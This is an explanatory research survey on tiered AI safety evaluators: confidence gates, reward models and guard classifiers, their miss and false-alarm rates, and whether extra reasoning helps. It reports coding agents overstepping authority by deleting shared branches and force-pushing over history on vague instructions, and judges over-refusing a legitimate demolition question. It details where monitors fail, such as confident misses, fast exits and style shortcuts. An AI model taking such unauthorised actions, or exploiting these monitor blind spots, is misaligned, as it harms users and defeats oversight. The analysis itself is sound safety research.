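# Error costs and the scrutiny of safety judgments in tiered AI oversight

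## Tiered evaluators and the two kinds of safety error

A tiered evaluator is an automated judge built in stages, called tiers. The first tier is cheap to run and checks every item, deciding most of them. A slower, more expensive and usually more accurate tier decides the rest. AI developers use tiered evaluators to screen requests to chatbots, check the chatbots' answers, approve or block the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and grade responses during training. Much of this work consists of safety judgments, which are decisions about whether a request, response or action is safe, or which of two responses is safer.

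*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces staged judging to an object detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. The detector's first layer used little computation to reject most negative examples, leaving the heavy computation for ambiguous ones. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies the idea to language models that grade text. A small model judges first, and a stronger one takes over only when the small model's confidence falls below a threshold.

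### One item's path through the tiers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident that makes a good test item. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Suppose a two-tier evaluator has to rule on that command before it runs. The first tier takes in the conversation and the command and returns the verdict "safe" with a confidence score of 0.82, the probability it assigns to that label. A confidence gate compares the score with a threshold, say 0.9. If the score had reached 0.9, the first tier's verdict would have been final, which is called a fast exit. Because the score is only 0.82, the gate escalates the item to the second tier for another judgment.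 The second tier checks what the command would do and what the user authorised, then returns "unsafe", and the evaluator blocks the deletion.

Some systems add a person as the last tier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But people are fallible too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine approval prompts. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the automatic check, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so the gap may well be smaller in real work. But the testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts,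 and that decline is harder to attribute to the test setting.

### The judges, and what they cost

The tiers commonly use three kinds of model. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and gives each response a numerical score, which developers use to train a language model. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model that grades material against written instructions, often after reasoning at length. A guardrail classifier, or guard model, is trained to label a user's request or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe.

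Running the strongest judge on everything would remove the need to decide what to escalate, but it is expensive. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured judges at both ends of the price range. JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each label and writes no text, cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and took a median of 0.15 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, cost about $12.18 per 1,000 and took a median of 1.89 seconds. At that rate, a million judgments cost about $12,000, and a developer pays this again for each new version of the model under test. On 1,500 ordinary comparisons between two responses, both judges scored 92.5%.

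Delay matters as well as money. The reward model in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can answer at once, which took 0.12 seconds, or reason first, which took 27 seconds. For live traffic, Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every conversation with a comparably capable model would cost up to twice as much as running the service.

### Misses and false alarms

An evaluator can make two kinds of error in a safety judgment. A miss is an unsafe item that it passes as safe, and a false alarm is a safe item that it treats as unsafe. The table follows 1,000 invented items, 100 of them unsafe, through a two-tier evaluator with a confidence gate. The last column shows the results if someone later ran the second tier on the items the first tier had kept.

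| Route and final verdict | Unsafe items | Safe items | All items | First-tier errors the second tier would have corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast exit, "unsafe" | 45 | 10 | 55 | 6 |
| Fast exit, "safe" | 12 | 633 | 645 | 9 |
| Escalated, "unsafe" | 35 | 20 | 55 | – |
| Escalated, "safe" | 8 | 237 | 245 | – |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 15 |

The evaluator makes 20 misses (12 + 8) and 30 false alarms (10 + 20), and it escalates 300 items. Three standard measures come from the same counts:

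- Sensitivity is the share of unsafe items that the evaluator catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of safe items that it passes: 870 of 900, or 96.7%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right: 80 of 110, or 72.7%.

Papers on guardrails often report the complements of sensitivity and specificity. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, uses the false negative rate, the share of unsafe content that reaches users (20% in the table), and the false positive rate, the share of safe content that the guardrail blocks (3.3% in the table). Positive predictive value, unlike the other measures, depends on how common unsafe items are. If 10 of the 1,000 items were unsafe instead of 100, only about one in five "unsafe" verdicts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

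A missed escalation is an item that the first tier got wrong and did not escalate, though the next tier would have got it right. The table has 15 missed escalations, of which 9 are also misses. The gate could not have fixed the other 11 misses. On 3 of them, the second tier would have repeated the first tier's error, and the other 8 were escalated but the second tier passed them. Wu and colleagues found 64 missed escalations in 14,632 comparisons with their own system. Slow reasoning could have corrected 1,523 of the fast mode's errors, and the gate escalated 1,459 of those.

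Overall accuracy doesn't show how errors divide between misses and false alarms. The evaluator in the table is right on 950 items, or 95%. Another evaluator might pass 2 unsafe items and stop 48 safe ones, giving it the same accuracy with a tenth of the misses. Which is better depends on the error-cost ratio, the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. At a ratio of 1, they tie. At a ratio of 20, the first evaluator's errors are equivalent to 430 false alarms (20 × 20 + 30) and the second's to 88 (2 × 20 + 48).

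Real judges show a milder version of this. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, asked JEV and GPT-6 Astra whether a source document supported each of 495 claims. The two had statistically indistinguishable balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 73.3% and 73.8%. Yet JEV approved 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra approved 28. Rejecting a sound claim leads to a retry or a hedge, as Do Rosario and Atef point out, while approving an unsupported one sends out a falsehood marked as verified.

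More deliberation can even make misses, the graver error, more common. Claude Code's first tier is a quick yes-or-no filter rather than a confidence gate, and only the actions it flags go on to a second tier that reasons. Anthropic found that the second tier cut false alarms on 10,000 real actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised misses on 52 real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. The miss rates are imprecise, since each of the 52 actions moves them by about two points. But this design can't reduce misses, because a tier that sees only blocked actions can lift blocks but never add them. To catch misses, the second tier would also have to review some of the actions the first tier judged safe.

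Designers may not always count a miss as worse than a false alarm. When Kramár and colleagues tuned a filter for cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models, they weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because real attacks are very rare. Those weights apply to rates, not to single errors. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate would affect 999 times as many requests as a one-point rise in the miss rate, so a tenfold weight would imply that one miss counts about as much as 100 false alarms. If one request in eleven were an attack, the same weights would count a miss and a false alarm equally.

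### Uncertainty, difficulty and cost

A confidence gate responds to the first tier's uncertainty, meaning how evenly that tier spreads its probability over the possible verdicts. Uncertainty is easy to confuse with the item's difficulty, which is how often competent judges get it wrong, and with the cost of an error, which refers to the consequences of a wrong verdict.

Li and colleagues measured each item's difficulty by counting how many of 13 other LLM judges failed it, without using JEV's confidence. Uncertainty and difficulty often coincided in their data, but not always. On 200 general responses with no reference text to check against, JEV and two other judges agreed with human labels only 53.5% to 56% of the time, close to a coin flip, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. A confidence gate at 0.9 would have kept many of these very hard items.

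Confidence scores also have defects. Jung and colleagues found that LLM judges overestimate how often people would agree with them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before it answers and gives 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which leaves almost no room to set a threshold. Even a sound score may reflect uncertainty that a second tier cannot resolve. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish uncertainty due to thin training data, where a stronger judge may help, from uncertainty in human preferences themselves, where it may not. They escalated items based on the first kind and got better results than by escalating the same number at random. Do Rosario and Atef used JEV's plain probability to decide what to escalate and found that choosing at random worked as well.

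Error costs need their own scale. Anthropic graded the harm of agent actions from 0 to 10, without reference to how sure a judge was. A 0 was a fully reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file, a 7 was deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 was irreversible damage to a whole company.

The distinction matters when an evaluator is confident but wrong, and the error does serious harm. For example, a user tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the repository's shared history. Anthropic lists this among the patterns behind its classifier's misses. The classifier correctly identified the force-push but counted the vague instruction as consent to it. Now suppose that a first tier labels the command "safe" at 0.97. The gate at 0.9 accepts the verdict, no further tier checks the command, and colleagues'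 work may be permanently lost. Overwriting a scratch file could also score 0.97 and skip further review in the same way.

### The argument for a stricter threshold

Below, "safety case" means a single item that raises a safety question. Safety engineers use the phrase differently, for a structured argument that a whole system is safe. The argument for treating safety cases more strictly is as follows.

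1. Confidence gates escalate an item when the first tier is unsure of its verdict, whatever an error on that item would cost.
2. First tiers tend to give safety cases high confidence, so these items often take the fast exit. In the system of Wu and colleagues, safety comparisons did so more often than any other category on both benchmarks that included them.
3. A miss on a safety case costs more than a false alarm, and more than a typical error on other items.
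4. Further tiers would catch some of the misses that the first tier keeps.
5. Therefore the gate should demand more confidence before it accepts a "safe" verdict on a safety case than before it accepts a verdict elsewhere.

The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. If the second tier repeats the first tier's confident mistakes, a stricter threshold adds delay and expense but very little safety. Li and colleagues found 2,332 items on which JEV reported full confidence. JEV was wrong on about 2% of them according to the benchmarks' labels, some of which are themselves faulty, and GPT-6 and JEV were either both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that cheap and fallback judges share errors most often where the cheap judge is most confident, which is where a gate keeps the cheap judge's verdict. The figures from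 Wu and colleagues are more encouraging, since slow reasoning would have corrected 64 (30%) of the 214 errors that their gate kept. None of these counts isolates unsafe items passed as safe, so the share of such misses that a further tier would catch could be anywhere from almost none to well over a third.

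## How confidence gates handle safety judgments

The most detailed evidence that first tiers give safety items high confidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who report how often their reward model takes the fast exit in each subject area. The model reads a user's prompt and two candidate responses, then picks the better response. In a safety comparison, a miss means picking the harmful response, and a false alarm means picking a refusal over a harmless, useful answer.

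### The gate in the Fast-Slow model

Wu and colleagues trained two versions, 4B and 8B, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both handle a comparison the same way.

1. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could open its answer. Whichever of the tokens "A" and "B" is more probable becomes the fast verdict.
2. The gate takes the gap between those two probabilities, C_I = |P(A) − P(B)|. A small gap means that the model is torn between the responses.
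3. The gate also checks how much probability has leaked to tokens that aren't verdicts at all. It takes the 20 most probable tokens other than "A" and "B" and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities. The result, C_T, is high when those tokens are very improbable and low when they have taken a noticeable share.
4. If C_I and C_T are both below their thresholds, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt. This makes the model reason at length and give a new verdict. Otherwise the fast verdict stands.

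Each threshold is the mean of its measure over the training items that the fast mode judged correctly. For the 8B model, the thresholds are 0.642 for the gap and 15.1 for the leakage measure, C_T. When nearly all the probability is on "A" and "B", a gap of 0.642 means a split of about 82% to 18%. A C_T of 15.1 means a typical probability of about 3 in 10 million for each of the other leading tokens.

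Suppose the 8B model gives A a probability of 60% and B 39%. The gap of 0.21 is far below the threshold, so the gate's decision depends on the leakage measure. If that measure is 14, the model reasons, but if it is 16, the gate accepts A even though the model's confidence in it is only 60%.

The published results don't quite fit this rule. If reasoning starts only when both measures are low, the combined gate should escalate fewer items than a gate using either measure alone, and so save more tokens. Wu and colleagues found the reverse in all six of their comparisons. With the 8B model on one benchmark, the combined gate saved 39% of tokens, against 58% for the gap alone and 43% for the leakage measure alone. This suggests that a low value on either measure was enough to start reasoning, unless the single-measure gates used different thresholds. The discrepancy affects how to interpret the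 safety figures, because a fast exit requires only one high measure under the written rule but two under the rule the results suggest.

Under both readings, the gate doesn't account for the subject of the comparison, the harm a wrong verdict could do or the direction of the error. The training doesn't account for these either. The reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason gave 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted answer, whatever the subject. The model's instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as things to consider, but not safety.

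The thresholds also reflect the mix of training data. Wu and colleagues list 14,621 chat comparisons, 3,027 on code and 2,352 on math, so chat makes up 73% of the total. Some of the "chat" items may concern safety. They come from a Skywork collection, and *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Skywork data used for a similar judge as covering chat, safety, math and code. Even if safety items were present, the gate would apply the same pair of thresholds to every subject. Judgments on a subject where the model is usually more confident than its training average will mostly take the fast exit, even if errors there are frequent or serious.

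### How often safety items take the fast exit

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on two benchmarks that include safety. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, covers chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench covers chat, math, code and safety, and is designed to be sensitive to small differences in content and misleading differences in style. The table gives the share of safety comparisons that each model decided in fast mode, then its safety accuracy in the always-fast, gated and always-slow modes.

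| Benchmark and model | Safety items settled fast | Next-highest category | Always fast | Gated | Always slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 4B | 78.9% | Chat, 57.8% | 86.4% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| RewardBench, 8B | 53.1% | Reasoning, 47.5% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 89.5% |
| RM-Bench, 4B | 83.4% | Chat, 39.0% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| RM-Bench, 8B | 60.2% | Chat, 32.7% | 93.1% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

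Safety has the highest share of fast exits in every row. The gap is widest on RM-Bench for the 4B model, which settled 83.4% of safety comparisons fast but only 7.4% of math comparisons and 1.2% of code comparisons.

On RM-Bench, the fast mode's confidence about safety may reflect higher accuracy. The 4B model's fast verdicts were right on 92.1% of safety comparisons, against 73.1% in math and 61.8% in code. On RewardBench, however, the 8B model settled more safety items fast than items of any other kind, even though its fast accuracy was lower on safety (86.3%) than on chat (88.1%) or reasoning (89.1%). The 4B model's fast accuracy on safety also ranked third of the four categories. So on RewardBench the models were more confident about safety than their accuracy justified, at least compared with other subjects.

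On RewardBench, the 8B model's gate sent 53.1% of safety items to the fast exit but saved only 38.8% of the tokens that full reasoning would have used on safety, compared with 46.1% on reasoning tasks. The safety items that took the fast exit would have needed, on average, a little over half as much reasoning as the escalated ones, so the gate was picking out comparisons that full reasoning would also have finished quickly. This is some evidence that these items were easy, although a short chain of reasoning can also be a hasty one.

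### Whether the fast exits cost accuracy

The accuracy columns in the table are evidence against the worry about low scrutiny. On safety, the gated model was never more than 0.2 percentage points below the same model reasoning about every item. The clearest case is the 4B model on RewardBench, which reasoned about only 21% of safety comparisons but got the same 2.5-point gain as it would have from reasoning about all of them. If the gate were skipping reasoning on safety items with errors that reasoning would reliably fix, the gap should be larger.

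Even with equal accuracy, the two modes can make different errors. Across all of RewardBench, the 8B model's slow mode corrected 671 fast errors and got 402 items wrong that the fast mode had right. Among the safety items that the gate kept, reasoning could have fixed some errors and introduced about as many new ones. If the fixed errors were misses and the new ones false alarms, the accuracy figures would not show the gain in safety.

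Wu and colleagues measured the low scrutiny of safety items but not any resulting harm, since they don't break down missed escalations by category. Of the 64 missed escalations mentioned earlier, 46 came from RM-Bench, 18 from RewardBench and none from JudgeBench, a third benchmark, which has no safety category. Any number of the 64 could therefore involve safety. The count also covers only the 8B model, and the 4B model kept many more safety items. Wu and colleagues found that stricter thresholds reduce both missed escalations and fast exits, but they give no separate result for safety.

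### Two other gates

The judge that Zhu and colleagues built, also called CAMEL, uses a simpler gate. A model with 14 billion parameters gives a first verdict, "A" or "B", and the gate takes the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two. If the difference is at least 5, the verdict stands. Otherwise the model writes a short reflection and gives a final verdict. A difference of 5 corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1, or a probability of 99.3% for the chosen response.

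CAMEL's threshold sounds far stricter than the Fast-Slow gate's 82%, but CAMEL kept 67% of RewardBench items, compared with 46% for the 8B Fast-Slow model. Models trained differently spread their probabilities differently, so the threshold alone isn't enough to tell how much scrutiny a gate produces.

CAMEL's confidence tracks its accuracy. On RewardBench, 3.0% of its high-confidence verdicts were wrong, compared with 19.0% of the rest. On the harder RM-Bench, the figures were 12.5% and 37.3%. Zhu and colleagues made the model reflect on the high-confidence errors anyway, which corrected 10 of 61 on RewardBench and 385 of 877 on RM-Bench. Those 385 were missed escalations and made up about 3% of all RM-Bench comparisons, roughly five times the rate for the 8B Fast-Slow model.

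Applying a stricter threshold to every item sends many more items to reflection, often for little gain in accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues raised the threshold from 5 to 7, the share of RewardBench items sent to reflection rose from 33% to 74%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 points. On RM-Bench, the share rose from 41% to 76%, and accuracy rose by 2.3 points. On JudgeBench, accuracy fell slightly as reflection increased.

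Zhu and colleagues don't report fast exits by subject, so we can't tell how many safety items CAMEL decided that way. They tell the judge to put safety first and eliminate any response with harmful content "without further comparison". But this affects only which response the judge chooses. The gate applies the same threshold of 5 to every item, and the training reward is +1 for a correct final verdict and −1 for a wrong one, whatever the subject.

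The router of Xu and colleagues escalates a comparison from a fast model with 8 billion parameters to a stronger judge, the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when the fast model was trained on too little similar data. The router's score does not depend on the stakes either.

The uncertainty router did better than random selection overall, but not on safety in RewardBench. When 42.5% of all comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1, uncertainty routing reached 90.0% accuracy on safety and random routing reached 91.6%. When 24.1% went to DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 89.8% and 90.2%.

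Luck probably explains part of that lead. The fast model alone scored 89.4% on these safety items and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 91.1%, so sending a random 42.5% of them to DeepSeek-R1 should give about 90.1% on average. The random run beat even DeepSeek-R1 alone, which can happen by chance but shouldn't be expected to happen again. The uncertainty router scored 90.0%, almost exactly what random selection should achieve, so on this benchmark the uncertainty score seems to have neither helped nor hurt the selection of safety items. It did help on reasoning tasks, where it raised accuracy from 90.0% to 97.0%, compared with 91.9% for random routing.

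Uncertainty routing did better on safety in RM-Bench. With 44.1% of comparisons escalated, it scored 92.7%, compared with 91.6% for random routing and 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. On RewardBench, the router may have sent few safety items to the stronger judge, or it may have sent many without the stronger judge improving accuracy. Xu and colleagues don't report what share of safety items they escalated, so either explanation is possible.

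### Why safety items may look easy

One possible reason is that the two responses in a safety comparison often differ on the surface. In an RM-Bench item that Zhu and colleagues reproduce, a user asks how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. One response explains how to craft a sword, and the other declines in a single sentence to help with anything that could cause harm. A model can tell these apart from their opening words. But it may have to find one wrong step in the middle of a long calculation to compare two worked algebra solutions.

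Surface cues can produce confidence in a wrong verdict as well as a right one. In a RewardBench item, another user asks how best to "destroy an old building" on their own property. One response refuses and suggests renovation. The other, which the benchmark marks as better, covers permits, asbestos checks and professional demolition firms. CAMEL picked the refusal at a confidence of 5.62, or odds of about 276 to 1, so the gate accepted the verdict. When Zhu and colleagues forced CAMEL to reflect, its reflection focused on the word "destroy" and it picked the refusal again. They list such over-refusal as one of three recurring types of high-confidence failure.

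Alarming words don't always bring high confidence. In the Minecraft comparison, CAMEL also picked the refusal, but at a confidence of only 0.13, close to even odds, even though "weapon" is at least as alarming a word as "destroy". The gate escalated the item, and reflection corrected the verdict.

Familiarity is another possible explanation. A reward model that has seen many training pairs in which the refusal is better can learn to recognise refusals and favour them, without working out whether a request is dangerous. This would make it quick and usually correct on typical safety comparisons. Results from older reward models that give scores without reasoning fit this account. In the RM-Bench results that Wu and colleagues compiled, one such model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 95.7% on safety but 60.6% on math and 54.5% on code, where guessing would give 50%. Most other models of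 this type also did far better on safety. But the scores would look the same if the safety comparisons were easier to judge on their merits.

The way the benchmarks are built may add to the effect. Wu and colleagues mention a known flaw in RewardBench's math items, in which the better answer often has its final result in a box while the worse one puts it after a heading. A model can use this difference to pick the better answer without checking any math. A safety category in which one response usually refuses and the other usually complies would offer a similar shortcut.

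None of the three papers tests these explanations against one another. One test would be to rewrite the paired responses so that they match in politeness, length and caution of tone, and differ only in whether they contain something harmful. If the first tier's confidence fell sharply, its earlier confidence came from style. The result would matter especially for agents, because an evaluator judging a single command, such as the force-push in the earlier example, has no refusal to compare it with. High confidence on paired benchmarks may therefore not carry over to judgments of single commands.

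### What a benchmark's safety score counts

The Minecraft and demolition comparisons also complicate the accuracy figures. Refusal is the wrong choice in both, so a judge that picks it makes a false alarm. A judge that picks instructions for real harm over a refusal makes a miss. Accuracy counts both errors equally, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report them separately within their safety scores.

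The 8B Fast-Slow model with its gate got 10.6% of RewardBench's safety comparisons wrong, but the cost of those errors depends on how many times it chose a harmful response and how many times it chose a needless refusal. A later section derives a rule that includes these costs and requires both counts.

The right remedy also depends on whether the errors are false alarms or misses. If first tiers appear confident on safety because they favour refusals, many of their confident errors will be false alarms, like the demolition verdict. Requiring more confidence before accepting a "safe" verdict would not correct those errors. It would help only with confident misses, and none of the three papers reports how many there are.

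### Larger and newer judges

These models are small by current standards, and Wu and colleagues warn that confidence may behave differently at much larger scales. Their 4B model settled 83.4% of RM-Bench safety items fast, compared with 60.2% for the 8B model, while the share for code rose from 1.2% to 27.1%. The threshold for the gap between "A" and "B" was almost identical in the two models, so the change came mainly from how they distributed their probabilities. Safety still had the most fast exits, but by a much smaller margin. With only two sizes from one model family, it's hard to say whether the margin would keep shrinking.

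Newer gates run on somewhat larger models. In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) tested four models with up to 27 billion parameters on 8,359 decisions with fixed answer options. Their gate, too, sent very different shares of different tasks to reasoning. With their featured model, it escalated 99.7% of date comparisons but 9.8% of decisions in one test of sorting customer requests by intent, where the direct answer was already right 95.5% of the time. They mention checking whether a message breaks a policy as a typical use of such models, but none of their 15 data sources is a dedicated safety test.

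Their results do show a general weakness of confidence gates, which is that low confidence identifies answers likely to be wrong but not which of them reasoning would correct. The gate sent 97.8% of chess puzzles to reasoning, which raised accuracy only from 40.4% to 45.8%. Ding and colleagues also tried asking the model beforehand whether it could make a decision at a glance. On three of the four models, this ranked decisions for escalation better than confidence did. For safety, the corresponding question is whether reasoning would correct the errors that remain among confident verdicts. The answer depends on how reasoning and non-reasoning judges compare on safety.

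*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that lets the model answer directly if its top option has a probability of at least 0.9, and has it reason otherwise. On the Decision Index, a collection of public benchmarks, the models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters reasoned on roughly 33%, 29% and 28% of questions, respectively. These averages can conceal large differences between subjects. On RM-Bench, the 4B Fast-Slow model answered about a third of all items directly, but more than four-fifths of the benchmark's safety items.

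## Whether more deliberation improves a safety judgment

Escalating more safety items reduces misses only if the next tier catches unsafe items that the first tier passes. One way to test this is to give a model the same items with and without reasoning, keeping everything else as similar as possible. On average, reasoning improves safety judgments much less than it improves judgments about math or code.

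### The case against longer reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared the two modes of Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. They tested versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks, two of which include safety. RewardBench has 740 safety comparisons, and its successor RewardBench 2 has 450 safety items. Reasoning greatly improved accuracy on math and coding, but on safety it brought only small gains and sometimes lowered accuracy.

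The judges' written explanations suggest why. In one math comparison, the non-reasoning judge preferred the more detailed solution despite a counting error, while the reasoning judge redid the sum and found the error. Reasoning added little when surface cues already pointed to the right answer, and it sometimes made judgments worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. A safety comparison between a refusal and a harmful answer often has such cues.

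Two features of the test may have made the safety gains look smaller. First, the non-reasoning judge also wrote a short explanation before its verdict, so the test compared a little deliberation with a lot. Second, the instructions told both judges to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity, but not safety, so the reasoning judge had no extra guidance on what counts as unsafe to use in its longer deliberation.

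Zhang and colleagues also built RACER, a router that uses a small neural network to decide which comparisons should get reasoning, based on a numerical summary of the prompt and both responses. Its training rewards correct verdicts while keeping average token use within a budget. Training can also give extra weight to the examples that the current routing handles worst, to prepare the router for unfamiliar data. With two judges based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RACER reached 80.4% accuracy using about 2.5 times as many tokens as never reasoning, while reasoning about everything reached 79.9% using 4.1 times as many. Asking the model whether it needed to reason didn't work, because Qwen3 answered yes on more than 99% of items.

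RACER counts all correct verdicts equally. If reasoning rarely improves safety accuracy, a router like this should use its reasoning budget on math and code, leaving even less deliberation for safety items. That makes sense if a missed safety violation does no more harm than a wrong verdict on an algebra problem, but not if it does far more.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a stricter test on guard models. Na trained two copies of a small Llama model on 127,465 labelled examples, each with a written chain of reasoning, from the team behind GuardReasoner, a guard that reasons before it labels. One copy learned to write the reasoning and then the label, and the other learned to write only the label. The copy that reasoned had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of 81.35, and the other scored 81.42, averaged over harmful requests,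 harmful responses and refusals. With a different base model, T5, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97, but Na treats this as weaker evidence because the way T5 generates text may explain part of the drop.

Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that reads the text once without generating any text. It scored 82.90, compared with 82.05 and 82.50 for GuardReasoner models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and it used about a hundredth of the computation of the 1-billion-parameter model. Because these models differ in more than reasoning, the comparison shows only that a small classifier can be good enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a similar result for judging responses. A 2-billion-parameter guard without reasoning averaged 77.31, compared with 76.56 for a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons, although reasoning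 guards scored slightly higher on three of the smaller test sets.

Na argues that the guard's verdict is usually settled before it writes its reasoning. Generating the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5% of inputs. A classifier reading the model's internal state also gave the same average confidence in "harmful", about 0.67, near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict. Neither result is conclusive, because reasoning that corrected the same initial judgment every time would also produce stable verdicts, and an average can stay flat while confidence rises on some items and falls on others. But if Na is right, a second tier that only switches on reasoning in the first-tier model will repeat most of the first tier's mistakes.

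### Misses at a fixed false-alarm rate

Accuracy and F1 both mix misses with false alarms. To separate them, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fixed the false-alarm rate and measured sensitivity (recall). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the GuardReasoner data and averaged its results over nine safety test sets. With at most 1% of safe items flagged, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

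Reasoning improved overall accuracy but caused this drop because it also made the model more confident in some wrong judgments. In one example, a model first gave a safe request a 9% chance of being unsafe, then reached 99% as it reasoned. At its normal threshold, the trained model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe items and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. That is 153 false alarms per 1,000 safe items, many with scores close to 100%. A 1% limit on false alarms allows only ten. To meet that limit, the threshold has to rise above nearly all of those mistaken scores, and most of the correctly flagged unsafe items then fall below it too.

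Na found a similar gap. At a 1% false-alarm rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of unsafe items, while a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The two results aren't fully independent, since both use the GuardReasoner data. But Chegini and colleagues also saw the pattern in models without this training, including some built to reason.

This is a strong argument against using a reasoning judge to screen all traffic when false alarms must stay rare. It matters less for a second tier. If only 30% of safe items reach that tier, wrongly flagging about 3.3% of them adds just one percentage point to the overall false-alarm rate. The reasoning model of Chegini and colleagues caught 32.2% of unsafe items at a 3% false-alarm rate and 46.0% at 5%. Escalated items are probably harder than average, so these figures may overstate how well a real second tier would perform.

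Chegini and colleagues found that the judge did better with reasoning than without it once it was allowed more false alarms. An operator who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm would accept more false alarms, and so might prefer the judge that reasons. Combining the scores from both modes kept most of the benefits of each, which suggests that the second tier's score shouldn't always replace the first tier's.

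### Evidence that extra scrutiny helps

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several guard models, including GuardReasoner and RSafe, as evidence that reasoning helps to detect unsafe content. Na objects that comparisons of models with and without reasoning often change the model's size, design or training data as well.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, avoided most of these problems by testing Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on RewardBench. They showed each pair of responses in both orders so that a preference for the first or second position couldn't distort the result. They also tried to improve the non-reasoning judge by giving it seven worked examples, a reference answer from a stronger model, or a rubric (a written checklist for the judgment). The table gives accuracy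 on safety.

| Model | No help | Reasoning | Seven examples | Reference answer | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.8% | 48.1% | 58.0% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 71.6% | 71.7% | 79.8% | 67.9% | 84.5% |
| 4 billion | 84.2% | 87.7% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Computation, 4 billion | 1.00 | 1.50 | 7.62 | 1.24 | 1.26 |

Reasoning added almost nothing to safety accuracy for the two smaller models and 3.5 points for the largest. On RewardBench's reasoning tasks, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%. Despite the paper's title, its safety results largely agree with those of Zhang and colleagues. They are also close to the gains of roughly one to three points that Wu and colleagues measured when their reward model reasoned about every safety comparison.

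The rubric did far better, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 11 points for about a quarter more computation. Jayarao and colleagues argue that safety judgments depend on a policy, and that a checklist gives the judge the policy's requirements. Their rubrics describe a proper refusal, penalise hedging and partial help with harmful requests, and include a warning against refusing safe ones. They write that rubrics beat reasoning on safety across model sizes, but the smallest model did worse with a rubric than with no help. That model scored below 50% either way, so it was probably too weak to follow the checklist.

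The rubric's advantage may be smaller in practice. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench, including the five parts of its safety category. Within each part, the better response is always of the same kind. In one part it is a helpful answer to a harmless request that sounds dangerous, and in others it is a refusal. A rubric written for a single part can therefore contain hints about the answer. A deployed judge receives requests without being told which kind they are, so it would need one rubric for all of them.

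Reasoning also made safety verdicts more stable. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its safety verdict 93.4% of the time with reasoning and 88.9% without. When they added a claim that 90% of people preferred one response, the figures were 93.7% and 90.3%. This stability matters if users or agents can influence the text the judge reads.

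Na concedes that current guardrail benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. Most test items are short or have the decisive content near the start, and a single linear boundary in LeanGuard's internal representation separates harmful from harmless items quite well. Na expects reasoning to help more when a policy has several steps, when rules interact, or when the judge has to look something up.

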